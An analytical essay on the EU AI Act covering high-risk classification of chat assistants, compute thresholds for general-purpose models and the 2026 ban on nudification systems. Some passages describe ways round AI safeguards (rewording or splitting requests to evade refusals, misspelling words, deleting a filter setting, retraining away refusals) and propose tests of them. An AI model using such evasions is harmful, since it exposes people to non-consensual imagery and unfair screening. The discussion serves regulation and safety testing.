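Critics who make these arguments overstate what the Commission wrote. Paragraph 12 does not apply to a provider that sets consistent limits, however capable its system is. Nor does the Commission ask providers to prevent every high-risk use. A provider may not see what its customers do, but it controls its own advertising and knows at launch what it has promised on its website. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence on feasible and foreseeable uses, but that would leave the rule in place, because the rule is in the preceding sentence and the one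 BSA objects to only identifies the clearest cases.

BSA is more convincing when it asks the Commission for examples of when contracts and product documents limit high-risk uses "consistently", since paragraph 12 gives none. A company that sells in twenty languages through local resellers needs to know whether one careless brochure would undo its exclusion. But BSA's own proposal is too generous. It would keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider clearly presented it as general and not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Nearly every chat assistant meets that condition, and the provider would not even have to tell customers not to use the assistant for hiring.

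BSA also objects to how paragraphs 75 and 90 treat components. Under Article 6(3), a tool that only performs a narrow procedural task can be exempt from the high-risk class. BSA says that under these paragraphs the tool loses its exemption once somebody builds it into a larger system that influences important decisions. Its maker could then have high-risk duties because of another company's choice. The passage BSA quotes from paragraph 75 removes the exemption without saying that the toolmaker is responsible for the larger system, so the Commission could address much of this complaint by stating who is responsible.

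Small developers have been less hostile to paragraph 12. ACT, an association of small technology firms, treats it as a starting point in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). ACT asks the Commission to confirm that a narrow app built on a general model stays out of the high-risk class if its maker states the limits clearly in all its materials. This seems right on the present wording, since the maker of a recipe app does not offer to rank job applicants, even if the underlying model could do it. ACT also wants practical guidance on documenting such limits, and DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, asks for more legal certainty about intended purpose.

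### Dantas's reply

Abel Dantas thinks the large model providers have criticized a different rule from the one the Commission wrote. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, he replies that ability alone does not make a system high-risk under paragraph 12, and that a provider can stay out of the class by genuinely limiting the high-risk uses. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission's AI Office and has roughly 180 members, including OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic.

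Dantas gives providers three choices. They can meet the high-risk duties for the high-risk parts of the system, treat the whole system as high-risk, or build a version that blocks the high-risk uses. They cannot sell an unconstrained system and skip the duties. If a company believes that a use listed in Annex III, such as grading students, should not be there, Dantas wants it to argue that openly. The Commission can remove uses from the annex under certain conditions.

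Paragraph 12 does offer the way out that Dantas describes, but it doesn't clearly support his first choice, because the Commission classifies the system as a whole. A company could get a similar result by selling a separate, fully documented recruiting tool and excluding hiring from its general assistant.

Excluding high-risk uses also changes who has the duties. If the assistant is already high-risk, an employer that uses it to rank applicants is normally a deployer, and the chat company remains the provider. If the chat company has properly excluded hiring, the same employer changes the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. A few consistent sentences in the chat company's documents could thus move the provider's duties to an employer that may not know it has them. CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation, wants the Commission to specify when deployers become providers,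 according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*.

### Can refusals stop applicant ranking?

Dantas argues that companies can block particular uses by technical means because they already do. ChatGPT refuses to explain how to build a bomb, although it has learned enough to do so, because its provider trained it to refuse. He thinks the same provider could block its use in hiring. BSA denies that any provider could block every foreseeable high-risk use, and neither side gives test results.

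Chat systems can refuse bomb-making requests more easily than requests to rank job applicants, because both the bomb-making request and its answer contain recognisably dangerous content. Even so, users have sometimes got past those refusals. Ranking applicants only requires reading, comparing and sorting, which assistants routinely do for other purposes. A recruiter could avoid a refusal by asking for a ranking of ten "profiles" instead of "applicants", or by getting a score for each CV in a separate conversation and sorting the scores in a spreadsheet. A job seeker who pastes in her own CV and an advertisement, and asks how well they match, may send exactly the same text as a recruiter, so a refusal strict enough to stop the recruiter would also stop her.

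However, recruiters have less reason than a bomb-maker to get around a refusal. Most of them just want to screen CVs quickly, and many work for companies with a legal department. If the assistant declined and explained that its maker excludes hiring from its intended uses, many would probably buy a dedicated recruiting tool instead. Refusals could therefore prevent much of the everyday use that worries legislators, even if determined users could get around them.

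A useful test would measure both kinds of error. Testers could give the assistant the same CVs with direct requests, reworded requests and requests split across several conversations, and count how often it produced scores or a ranking. They would also count how often it refused to help job seekers, or managers who only wanted to compare suppliers. A provider could run this test before launch and after each change to the model.

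### Narrow wording and narrow behaviour

Such a test might make little difference to an assistant's classification, because paragraph 12 is about what the provider's documents contain. Under the draft's current wording, and assuming the company has dealt with the other listed uses, the likely results for hiring are as follows.

| The company's materials | Assistant ranks CVs on request | Assistant refuses to rank CVs |
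|---|---|---|
| Offer it for everything | High-risk | Probably high-risk, because the materials set no consistent limit |
| Exclude hiring clearly in every document | Probably not high-risk | Not high-risk |

A company could therefore remove recruitment from its advertising, exclude it as a use in every document, and still sell an assistant that ranks CVs for anyone who asks. A competitor that blocked CV ranking but still promoted its assistant for recruitment would probably stay in the high-risk class, although its product would be safer for applicants.

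Judging a system by its documents has practical advantages. An authority can read a brochure in an afternoon, whereas testing an assistant takes longer and the provider may change the model the following month. Clear wording can also influence customers. An employer told on every page that the assistant is not for hiring is less likely to use it for hiring by accident, and has a weaker excuse if it does.

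William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* warns that contractual exclusions will not protect a provider unless they have "coherent operational substance". That phrase is the law firm's own, and paragraph 12 has no equivalent. In the final version, the Commission could require any company that excludes a use to take proportionate steps against it, such as refusing obvious requests and closing the accounts of customers who openly break the rule. The Commission would have to accept that these measures sometimes fail, because BSA's objection would be correct if complete prevention were required.

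Even a stricter paragraph 12 would cover only uses that the Act already lists, so it would not make an assistant high-risk for undressing people in photographs. It also would not apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights without building a system around them, whatever the model can do.

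## The case for regulating general models by their capability

Chapter V of the Act attaches duties to general-purpose models themselves. These duties depend mainly on what a model can do, so they apply even to a developer that only publishes the weights.

The argument for this approach starts from the fact that many products can share one model. If a language model scores applicants with foreign surnames lower, every hiring tool built on it may do the same. A small firm that makes one of these tools usually can't retrain the model, and its own workaround doesn't help applicants screened by a competitor's tool. A correction by the model's developer could help all of them. Dangerous abilities can also spread from a model to the products built on it. If an image model can turn a holiday photograph into a realistic nude, anybody who builds a site on it gets that ability, and closing one site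 leaves the model available to the next.

The original developer also chooses the training images, and a company that rents or downloads the model cannot change that choice. Checking the images is laborious but feasible. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data affect unsafe image generation, ran a safety classifier over 7.94 million images in about 370 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip). At that rate, a collection a hundred times larger would take about 37,000 GPU-hours, which would be a serious expense for a start-up but a modest one for a large technology company.

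### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission lists five duties for the provider of a general-purpose model:

- It keeps technical documentation, including details of training and testing, which the AI Office can request.
- It gives companies that build on the model information about its capabilities and limitations.
- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It publishes a summary of the content used for training.
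- It appoints a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

None of these duties requires a provider to stop its model from producing a particular kind of picture. The closest is the duty to publish a training summary, which must follow a template. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) describes the template, which requires providers to name the most relevant websites they scraped (the top 10% by amount of content) and explain what they did to keep illegal material out of the training data. A regulator could therefore learn whether pornographic sites supplied many of the images. But most adult pornography is lawful, so a developer could remove every illegal picture and still train a model that draws naked bodies very well.

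Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the Commission gained powers to enforce Chapter V on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would do little about an open-weight model, since people who have downloaded it keep their copies. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

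A model provider's duties can also pass to a company that builds on the model. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but a company builds a nudification site on the model anyway and sells to customers in France. The Commission would then treat that company as the model's provider, so it would have to document a model it didn't train.

### The relief for open-source models

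Providers of open-source models are exempt from three of the five duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They do not have to keep documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative. The legislators reasoned that a model is already transparent if its weights, its architecture and information on its use are public. This is only partly convincing, because a small company cannot tell from the weights what data the model was trained on. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, as the Commission accepts, open release may reveal little about training data.

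A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it without paying. A ban on commercial use or a fee for larger users disqualifies it. Thunder Compute, a cloud computing company, lists the licences of the main open-weight image models. Going by its list, Z-Image and Qwen-Image should qualify. FLUX.2 [dev] should not, because its free licence excludes commercial use, and neither should Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is free only for companies with annual revenue below $1 million. The licences that carry the lightest duties are therefore also the ones that best suit a nudification business, because they let it charge customers without asking permission.

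A developer can forbid abuse in its licence and still keep the open-source exemptions. The Commission accepts specific, proportionate licence terms against uses that pose a significant risk to fundamental rights, and a ban on using the model to undress people in images without their consent should qualify. To enforce the ban, the developer would still have to find violators, many of whom would be anonymous.

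### The threshold of 10^23 operations

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model sets no threshold for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) supply one. Under their indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications) and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

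The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations for training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. It raised the figure because the smaller models it had used as examples came from academic and non-profit research. Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, and developers can estimate it fairly easily, but the Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

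The guidelines largely settle whether an image model can be general-purpose. The Commission regards such models as narrower than language models but includes them because they can produce many kinds of images. A provider can still show that a model above the threshold does only a narrow set of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to fill in damaged or missing parts of images.

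Nudification can work by erasing the clothes from a photograph of somebody and having a model fill the gap. A developer that trained a model only to do this could cite the Commission's example to argue that its model is too narrow for Chapter V. If that argument succeeded, the chapter would impose more duties on the maker of a versatile image model than on the maker of a model built for abuse.

An annex to the guidelines explains how to estimate training compute from hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this to an image model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. It assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation:

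200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23

The Commission rounds the result to 10^23, which puts this model almost exactly at the threshold. Estimates may be wrong by up to 30%, so its developer could honestly report a figure above or below it.

### The one-third rule and the adapter

Under the guidelines, the adapter in the illustrative chain becomes a provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". If the adapter doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 instead, or a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk.

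A Commission spokesperson told reporters that many European companies modify existing models and that a small modification should not bring the full set of duties, according to the technology news site The Stack. The threshold is relative because the same adaptation takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated developers differently depending on the size of the model they started from.

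For a model trained with 10^23 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations. An A100 chip performs 1.5 × 10^14 operations per second on the Commission's assumptions, so one chip would need about 220 million seconds, or roughly 62,000 hours (seven years) of continuous use.

Typical adaptations are far smaller. *The Quadratic Geometry of Flow Matching* (2026) adapted FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image model, on a single workstation chip by training a small set of additional parameters. More compute is needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a program scores them, and the training favours whatever scored well. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports the compute used in two such jobs. In the table, an hour on any chip newer than the A100 generation counts as three A100-hours, the rate that paper uses for the H100.

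| Adaptation of an image model | Reported computing time | Share of the 62,000-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small adaptation of FLUX.1-dev | 14 to 21 hours on one chip | About 0.1% at most |
| Reinforcement learning, newer method | About 90 H100-hours | About 0.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, older method | About 2,000 A800-hours | About 3% |

These shares apply if the original model took 10^23 operations to train or the adapter has to use the fallback figure. They would be smaller if the original model took more. A third of the 10^22 operations first proposed would still have been about 6,200 A100-hours, three times the largest job in the table.

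An adapter who teaches an image model to undress people therefore almost certainly stays below the threshold. They also supply only a model, not a system, so they probably have no provider duties under the Act at all. Whether the new ban on nudification systems covers model weights alone is a separate question. A regulator could reply that the criterion is only indicative and that a new ability to undress people is a significant change in capabilities, however little compute it took. The wording of the guidelines allows this reading, but the Commission's summary supports it less, because it says that adapters become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and specifies the one-third test.

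Merging might be an exception. Combining the parameters of two existing models takes hardly any computing. Under the guidelines, a merged model's cumulative total includes the compute behind both models, but that total applies only to the test for systemic risk. If the Commission counted compute the same way for ordinary modifications, a hobbyist could become a model provider by merging two models.

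An adapter that crossed the threshold would have duties only for its own modification. It would have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. With a qualifying open-source licence, it would need only the policy and the summary. It could complete both accurately even for a model designed to undress people in images.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

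Chapter V requires providers to reduce dangers only when a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a designated or presumed systemic-risk model, even an open-source one, must test it, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

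The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission accepts as a way of showing compliance, sets out how to do this. Under its safety and security chapter, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, providers must draw on a set of examples when they list possible systemic risks. These examples include risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

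These harms, however, are not among the four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For any other risk, the provider considers whether it is systemic, and the code treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an essential part of that. Undressing people in images hardly meets this condition, because much weaker models can do it. A provider could consider intimate images, conclude that its model adds no risk specific to the most advanced models, and take no further steps on them under the code.

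The incident rules may reach further. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives signatories 15 days to report their model's involvement in serious harm to a person's mental health, or in a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A campaign of fake nudes against a schoolgirl could meet either description, but the provider could report it only after finding out that its model had made the pictures.

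The code's safety chapter applies to few image models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and none was a dedicated image model. Stable Diffusion 3, an open-weight image model, was reportedly trained with less than 10^23, so it may fall below the threshold for a general-purpose model, let alone the one for systemic risk. Epoch AI's count predates newer open-weight models such as FLUX.2 and Z-Image, but to reach 10^25 an image model would need about a hundred times the compute of the Commission's billion-parameter example, or some 20 million A100-hours.

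Some systems that generate images or video are covered. Epoch AI's list includes GPT-4o, which generates images as well as text, and three video models, although the figures for those three are speculative. All four are closed models that run on their developers' servers. The open-weight image models that an anonymous site could download and adapt have mostly not been subject to the strictest duties.

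The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter would not want to extend it to intimate images. They assumed when writing it that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and they asked the Commission to confirm that those duties concern only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They also warned that the 10^25 compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, and suggested thresholds based on other factors. This narrow scope is sensible for preventing catastrophes, but it would leave intimate images to other rules.

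### Compute as a measure of this harm

Critics of the capability approach can argue that compute measures general power, which a model needs little of to undress a person in a photograph. The cost of training image models is also falling. *Asuka-FM* (2026) includes a cost comparison in which PixelGen-XXL, an image model with 1.1 billion parameters, took six days to train on eight H800 chips, for less than $3,000. At the speed the Commission assumes for the similar H100, that is about 2 × 10^21 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold for a general-purpose model. Yet a recital in the Act describes models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general, so size and compute can lead to different classifications of the same model. The comparison shows that a low compute figure no longer rules out a fairly large image model, but not that PixelGen-XXL could produce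 a convincing nude of a real person.

The one-third rule has a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes an image model that competes with larger ones, although training it took only about 19.3% of the compute used to train Z-Image. A company could use as much compute to modify Z-Image as Microsoft used to train Lens from scratch and still stay below the one-third threshold.

Defenders of regulating models could replace compute thresholds with direct tests of the ability. The Commission has already said that it may use benchmarks to decide which models are general-purpose. Testers could give an image model photographs of clothed adults who had agreed to take part, ask it to undress them, and count the convincing results. They could repeat the test after retraining the model for a day on one chip, since an abuser could afford that too. Signatories to the Code of Practice are already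 expected to test their safeguards against this kind of retraining. A direct test would be a better trigger for regulation than any compute threshold, but it might catch nearly every good open-weight image model. Legislators would then have to decide whether a developer may release such a model at all.

That decision is difficult because the ability to draw a naked body has lawful uses. Art students practise figure drawing, medical illustrators need accurate anatomy, and a surgeon may want to show a patient how she could look after breast reconstruction. A developer that removed all nudity from its training data would make its model worse for all three groups.

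The reply is that developers can target the abuse more narrowly. The Code of Practice encourages methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities, and gives the example of limiting biological dangers without damaging biomedical research. An image model could likewise draw a nude of an imaginary person for an anatomy lesson but refuse to undress a person in an uploaded photograph. This would protect most victims while barely restricting artists, as long as nobody removed the refusal by further training. The refusal would still be a problem for the surgeon, who starts from a photograph of a real patient. A hospital's software can record that patient's consent, but a model used on its own receives only the picture and the instruction.

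## The case for banning systems that lack safeguards against foreseeable abuse

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act made refusals of this kind a legal concern for companies that sell finished products. The argument for the amendments is that a stated purpose should not excuse a provider that could foresee abuse of its product and prevent it at reasonable cost.

Suppose a company sells an app for retouching holiday photographs. Its advertising never mentions nudity and its terms forbid it, but the app will produce a nude image of anyone in an uploaded picture if the user types one sentence. The company knows this, and a filter that its competitors already use would stop most attempts. The company chose to sell the app without the filter, yet a rule that assigns responsibility by purpose alone would blame only the user. That one filter could have protected thousands of people, most of whom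 had never heard of the app and so could do nothing to protect themselves.

The legislators accepted this argument but also kept the purpose test. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that providers intend for making intimate images of people without their consent. It also bans systems whose providers failed to guard against customers foreseeably using them this way.

### Two grounds for a ban

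The amendments published in the Official Journal of the European Union add two practices to the list in Article 5. Point (ba) covers non-consensual intimate material, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Each prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates such material. On its own, this wording could outlaw any image generator that can draw a convincing naked body with a real person's face, so Article 5(1a) limits the ban on supply to two grounds.

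One ground is that making the prohibited material is the system's intended purpose, in the Act's ordinary sense. The other ground is missing safeguards, and it requires all of the following:

- The prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions.
- The outcome is reproducible.
- A user can obtain it without "significant technical modification".
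- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that comes to light.

The features in the first condition range from training to the buttons on a web page, so a company that builds a wrapper around somebody else's model is responsible for the dangerous abilities of the model it chose. The legislators did not define "reproducible". The word presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain twice, but a trick that works one time in five would still be useful to an abuser, who can try again within seconds.

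Excluding a use in writing protects a provider much less under this ban than under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. An image app that undresses people on request is illegal without working safeguards, even if its documents forbid this use. The clothing shop with the swimwear tool has a lawful purpose, but it must also stop customers from using the tool to remove the swimwear.

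### Identifiable people and their consent

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. Realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the setting, so a believable nude of a politician on Mars would count, but a cartoon of the same politician would not. The ban does not cover pictures of imaginary adults, or pictures that leave intimate parts covered and show no sexual activity.

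Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. An adult performer's consent to one set of AI pictures does not extend to another set. A surgeon planning a breast reduction can show the patient the likely result if she consents. Recital 12 also leaves room for doctors to use such systems in diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

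A company can therefore run a lawful business that makes nude pictures of real people. Under recital 12, it should distribute its system with means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted. A tick box hardly meets this standard, because the person who ticks it may not be the person in the photograph. Matching a live selfie to the uploaded face would be better evidence, but the company would then hold face scans alongside nude pictures, and a data breach would harm the people the check was meant to protect. The company also could not tell from a selfie whether a partner had pressured the person into taking it.

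The consent check also has a weaker legal basis than it first seems, because it appears only in a recital, which helps courts interpret an article but does not create a duty by itself. The recital is also clumsily drafted, since it refers to systems intended for material "falling under this prohibition", which excludes material made with valid consent. The legislators most likely meant systems for intimate images of real people in general. On that reading, the operator of a site with no real check would struggle to show that it intends only consensual pictures.

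Under Article 5(1b), an edit counts as manipulation only if it exposes more of any intimate parts shown or changes the nature of any sexual activity. The ban therefore does not cover changing the background of an existing nude or sharpening its contrast. Providers of face-swapping apps could exploit this wording, because putting a colleague's face on a pornographic photograph exposes no more skin than the original did. The better answer is that the app has generated new intimate material of the colleague, since Article 5(1b) narrows only the meaning of "manipulation" and recital 12 describes the exception as covering mere enhancement. The Commission should still settle the point in its guidelines, because face-swapping is an obvious way to make this material.

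Point (bb) is stricter. A child cannot consent to sexual images, and the ban applies even if the child depicted does not exist. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that take reports of child abuse images, notes that generative tools can make realistic material without starting from a photograph of a child. The exception for minor edits does not apply, and the only exemption is for people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police officers investigating a crime or specialists testing whether a system's safeguards work. Anyone testing filters against child abuse material depends on this exemption, since they cannot recruit consenting subjects as testers of filters against adult nudes can. Because the exemption rests on national law, the same test could be legal in one member state and a crime in another.

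### Safeguards and the meaning of "adequate"

The safeguards that the legislators gave as examples in recital 12 range from choices made before training to the handling of complaints after launch. Different companies in the chain control different ones.

| Safeguard | How it works | Who can usually apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removes harmful material before training | Model developer |
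| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | Model developer, sometimes an adapter |
| Prompt controls | Check or restrict what users ask for | Company that runs the app |
| Output filters | Classify each picture and block prohibited ones | Company that runs the app |
| Usage restrictions and abuse detection | Limit what customers may do and identify repeat offenders | Company with user accounts |
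| Notice and action | Lets victims and others report misuse, and leads to a response | Company that can still change or withdraw the product |

The law places the duty on the provider of the system, regardless of who controls the individual measures. A small firm that rents a model cannot clean the model's training data, but it can check each picture before showing it to the customer. If no combination of measures available to the firm works well enough, it has to choose another model or drop the product. This could give model developers a commercial reason to build in refusals even where the ban does not apply to them, because app companies would prefer a model that needs fewer filters.

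Safeguards must be reasonable, meaning that they suit the specific system, and adequate, meaning that they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. A provider therefore needs evidence, such as records of how often testers defeated its filters. It must also account for foreseeable ways around the filters that involve no significant technical modification, such as misspelling a forbidden word.

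Article 5(1a) and recital 12 set slightly different standards. Under the article, safeguards should "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital it can be enough to sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital's version is more realistic, since no filter catches everything, but neither gives a figure. If an assistant edits ten million pictures a day and one request in 10,000 is an attempt to undress a real person, there are 1,000 attempts a day, and a filter that stops 99% of them still lets ten through. A regulator could judge the filter a great success because of its 99% rate, or a failure because it leaves more than 3,600 victims a year.

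A provider also has to respond when safeguards fail. If users share a prompt that defeats the filter, the provider should fix the weakness once it has seen the prompt or received a report. Recital 12 mentions monitoring and reporting, within the limits of privacy law, for companies that keep control of a system through a website or platform. An open-source developer has less control after release, so its corrective measures need only be reasonable given how it distributed the system. It could publish a repaired version and remove the old one from its own page, but it cannot change copies on other people's computers.

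### A nudification site, an image assistant and a download

The site company in the illustrative chain falls under the purpose ground because it advertises that it undresses people in photographs. Nobody needs to examine its filters, and it makes no difference that another firm trained the model and a third runs the servers. The simplest way to avoid a rule based only on purpose is to change the advertising. If the company called its site a "photo editor" instead, it would soon fall under the other ground, because undressing people would still be a foreseeable outcome and the site would still have no safeguards.

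The fines may worry such a company less than the ban itself. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with an annual turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000, which it might treat as a cost of business. An order to withdraw the service would hurt it more, if an authority could find the people behind it.

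A general image assistant is harder to judge. Its provider offers it for posters, birthday cards and product pictures, so the purpose ground does not apply. But the provider can foresee that people will try to use it to undress others in pictures, particularly after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised pictures of real women on a large scale around New Year 2026. Typing a request does not count as a technical modification, so the assistant's legality depends on its safeguards. If the provider blocks direct and reworded requests, checks the finished pictures and closes the accounts of repeat offenders, an occasional failure should not make the assistant illegal. If the provider leaves a widely shared trick working for months, the assistant may become a prohibited system even though it is advertised for the same uses as before.

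Suppose a downloadable program contains an image model, an interface and a filter that detects words such as "naked". A user can switch the filter off by deleting one line from a settings file. This is hardly a significant technical modification, so the filter gives the provider little protection.

Weak safeguards seem to be common on platforms where developers share their work. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's tests of leading image tools on Hugging Face, one of the largest such platforms. Seven of the nine tools undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation, though that figure must refer to a larger group than those nine. Nine tools are a small sample, but a plain prompt is the easiest attack to foresee, and a system that fails that test hardly has adequate safeguards.

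Refusal training would be stronger than a word filter, because the refusal is in the model's parameters and a user has to retrain the model to remove it. Whether that exempts the provider from the ban depends on what "significant" means. Retraining costs little, but it changes the model itself and requires some skill. If the Commission judged significance by cost, few open-weight image systems could avoid the ban, since a determined abuser can afford to retrain almost any of them. If it looked at whether the user had altered the model, a developer that trained in a solid refusal would be exempt. The second reading fits the words "technical modification" better and leaves room for open development. But loading a ready-made add-on file that the system was designed to accept should not count as a significant modification.

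### Publishing bare weights

In the illustrative chain, the adapter makes that add-on file but posts only a model, whereas both new prohibitions concern an AI *system*.

A few arguments favour covering the adapter anyway. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, and two of its example safeguards, data cleaning and refusal training, are part of developing a model. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems, in Article 2(12), does not cover prohibited ones. The legislators also said they wanted to ban the tools used for this abuse, and an adapted model contains nearly everything that makes such a tool dangerous.

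But the wording of Article 5 counts against this reading. In the same amending law, the legislators added "AI model" to Article 25(4) and wrote of "AI systems and models" in Article 4a, so they could have included models in Article 5 but did not. A court would also hesitate to extend a ban beyond its wording when it carries such large fines. The open-source passages make sense even if the ban does not cover bare weights, because developers also publish complete programs under open licences, and a program's maker may have trained the model inside it.

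The adapter's liability therefore probably depends on how they package the weights. If they post the weights with a program that lets visitors upload a photograph and see the result, they have published a system whose purpose is abuse, but they probably have not if they post the weights alone. Posting the weights with a short script that runs the model from a command line is a borderline case, because lawyers could argue either way about whether the script counts as an interface. An adapter who understood the law could delete the script and leave users to find one elsewhere. Chapter V does little to fill this gap, because an adaptation of this size almost never makes the adapter a model provider.

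*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls on the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which display a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app. Its audit searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 appeared on gateway sites and many of the other results were leftover search entries. The gateway figure still matters for the scope of the ban, because a site that only links to an app may neither place it on the market nor use it.

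Legislators could extend the ban to models without endangering general ones by prohibiting the publication of any model, or add-on to one, that its developer promotes for making intimate images of real people without consent. This would apply only the purpose ground to models, not the harder safeguards ground. Someone who adapts a general model and posts the file under a name that refers to undressing would be liable, but the original model's developer would not. Some adapters would switch to innocent names, but customers would then find their files less easily.

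### The private user

The ban on use is narrower than the ban on supply because, under Article 5(1a), it applies only when a deployer uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency may edit landscapes in a program that has no filters, and a magazine does not break the ban if its software produces a nude by accident. But a deployer who gets around a well-protected assistant's safeguards to undress someone in an image breaks the ban, even though the assistant's provider has done nothing wrong.

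Someone who undresses people in photographs for a fee is probably a deployer, but a pupil who does it to a classmate at home is not, so only other laws can apply to the pupil. Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, producing sexually explicit fakes and then making them accessible to the public without consent, where serious harm is likely. The directive sets a minimum, which may not cover a person who makes a picture and shows it to three friends on a phone. If the victim is under 18, the stricter criminal laws on child abuse material can also apply.

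There are good reasons to leave private users to criminal law. A product-safety authority has no experience of questioning fifteen-year-olds, and youth courts can weigh age and intent. A company or professional may face both a penalty under the Act and a prosecution for the same conduct, so the legislators used recital 15 to remind member states of the rule against punishing anyone twice for the same offence.

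Still, the exclusions for private users and bare weights may together leave a gap. Suppose a man downloads an adapted model, loads it into a general program for running image models and makes a fake nude image of a neighbour. Whoever adapted the model published only a model, the program's maker supplied software with no model in it, and the man acted privately. Perhaps nobody has breached the new ban, although making the same picture on a website would have involved a prohibited system. One could argue that the man became a provider by assembling a system and putting it into service for his own use. But a provider acts under its own name or trademark, which doesn't describe a private user well.

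### From the Spanish proposal to the May agreement

These limits partly reflect how quickly the legislators worked. The Commission's November 2025 proposal was meant to simplify the Act and postpone deadlines. Spain then proposed adding a ban to it. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' reactions up to late February. Belgium supported Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the rest of the package. Slovenia also supported it but warned against duplicating other EU laws. Finland opposed anything that could slow the negotiations, including new prohibitions, because companies needed to know their deadlines.

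Ireland's comment is the most relevant to general systems. Ireland supported a ban on AI systems that "enable" the generation of the material. Read literally, that word would cover almost every capable image assistant. Ireland also asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

The Council settled its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament followed on 25 March. Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* reports that Parliament's position also included a ban on non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Negotiators from both institutions met the next day, and by mid-April they had agreed that the ban should cover child sexual abuse material as well. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), they also agreed to word both bans narrowly so that they would not cover harmless systems. The member state chairing the Council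 thought the compromise wording reflected the Council's original text well.

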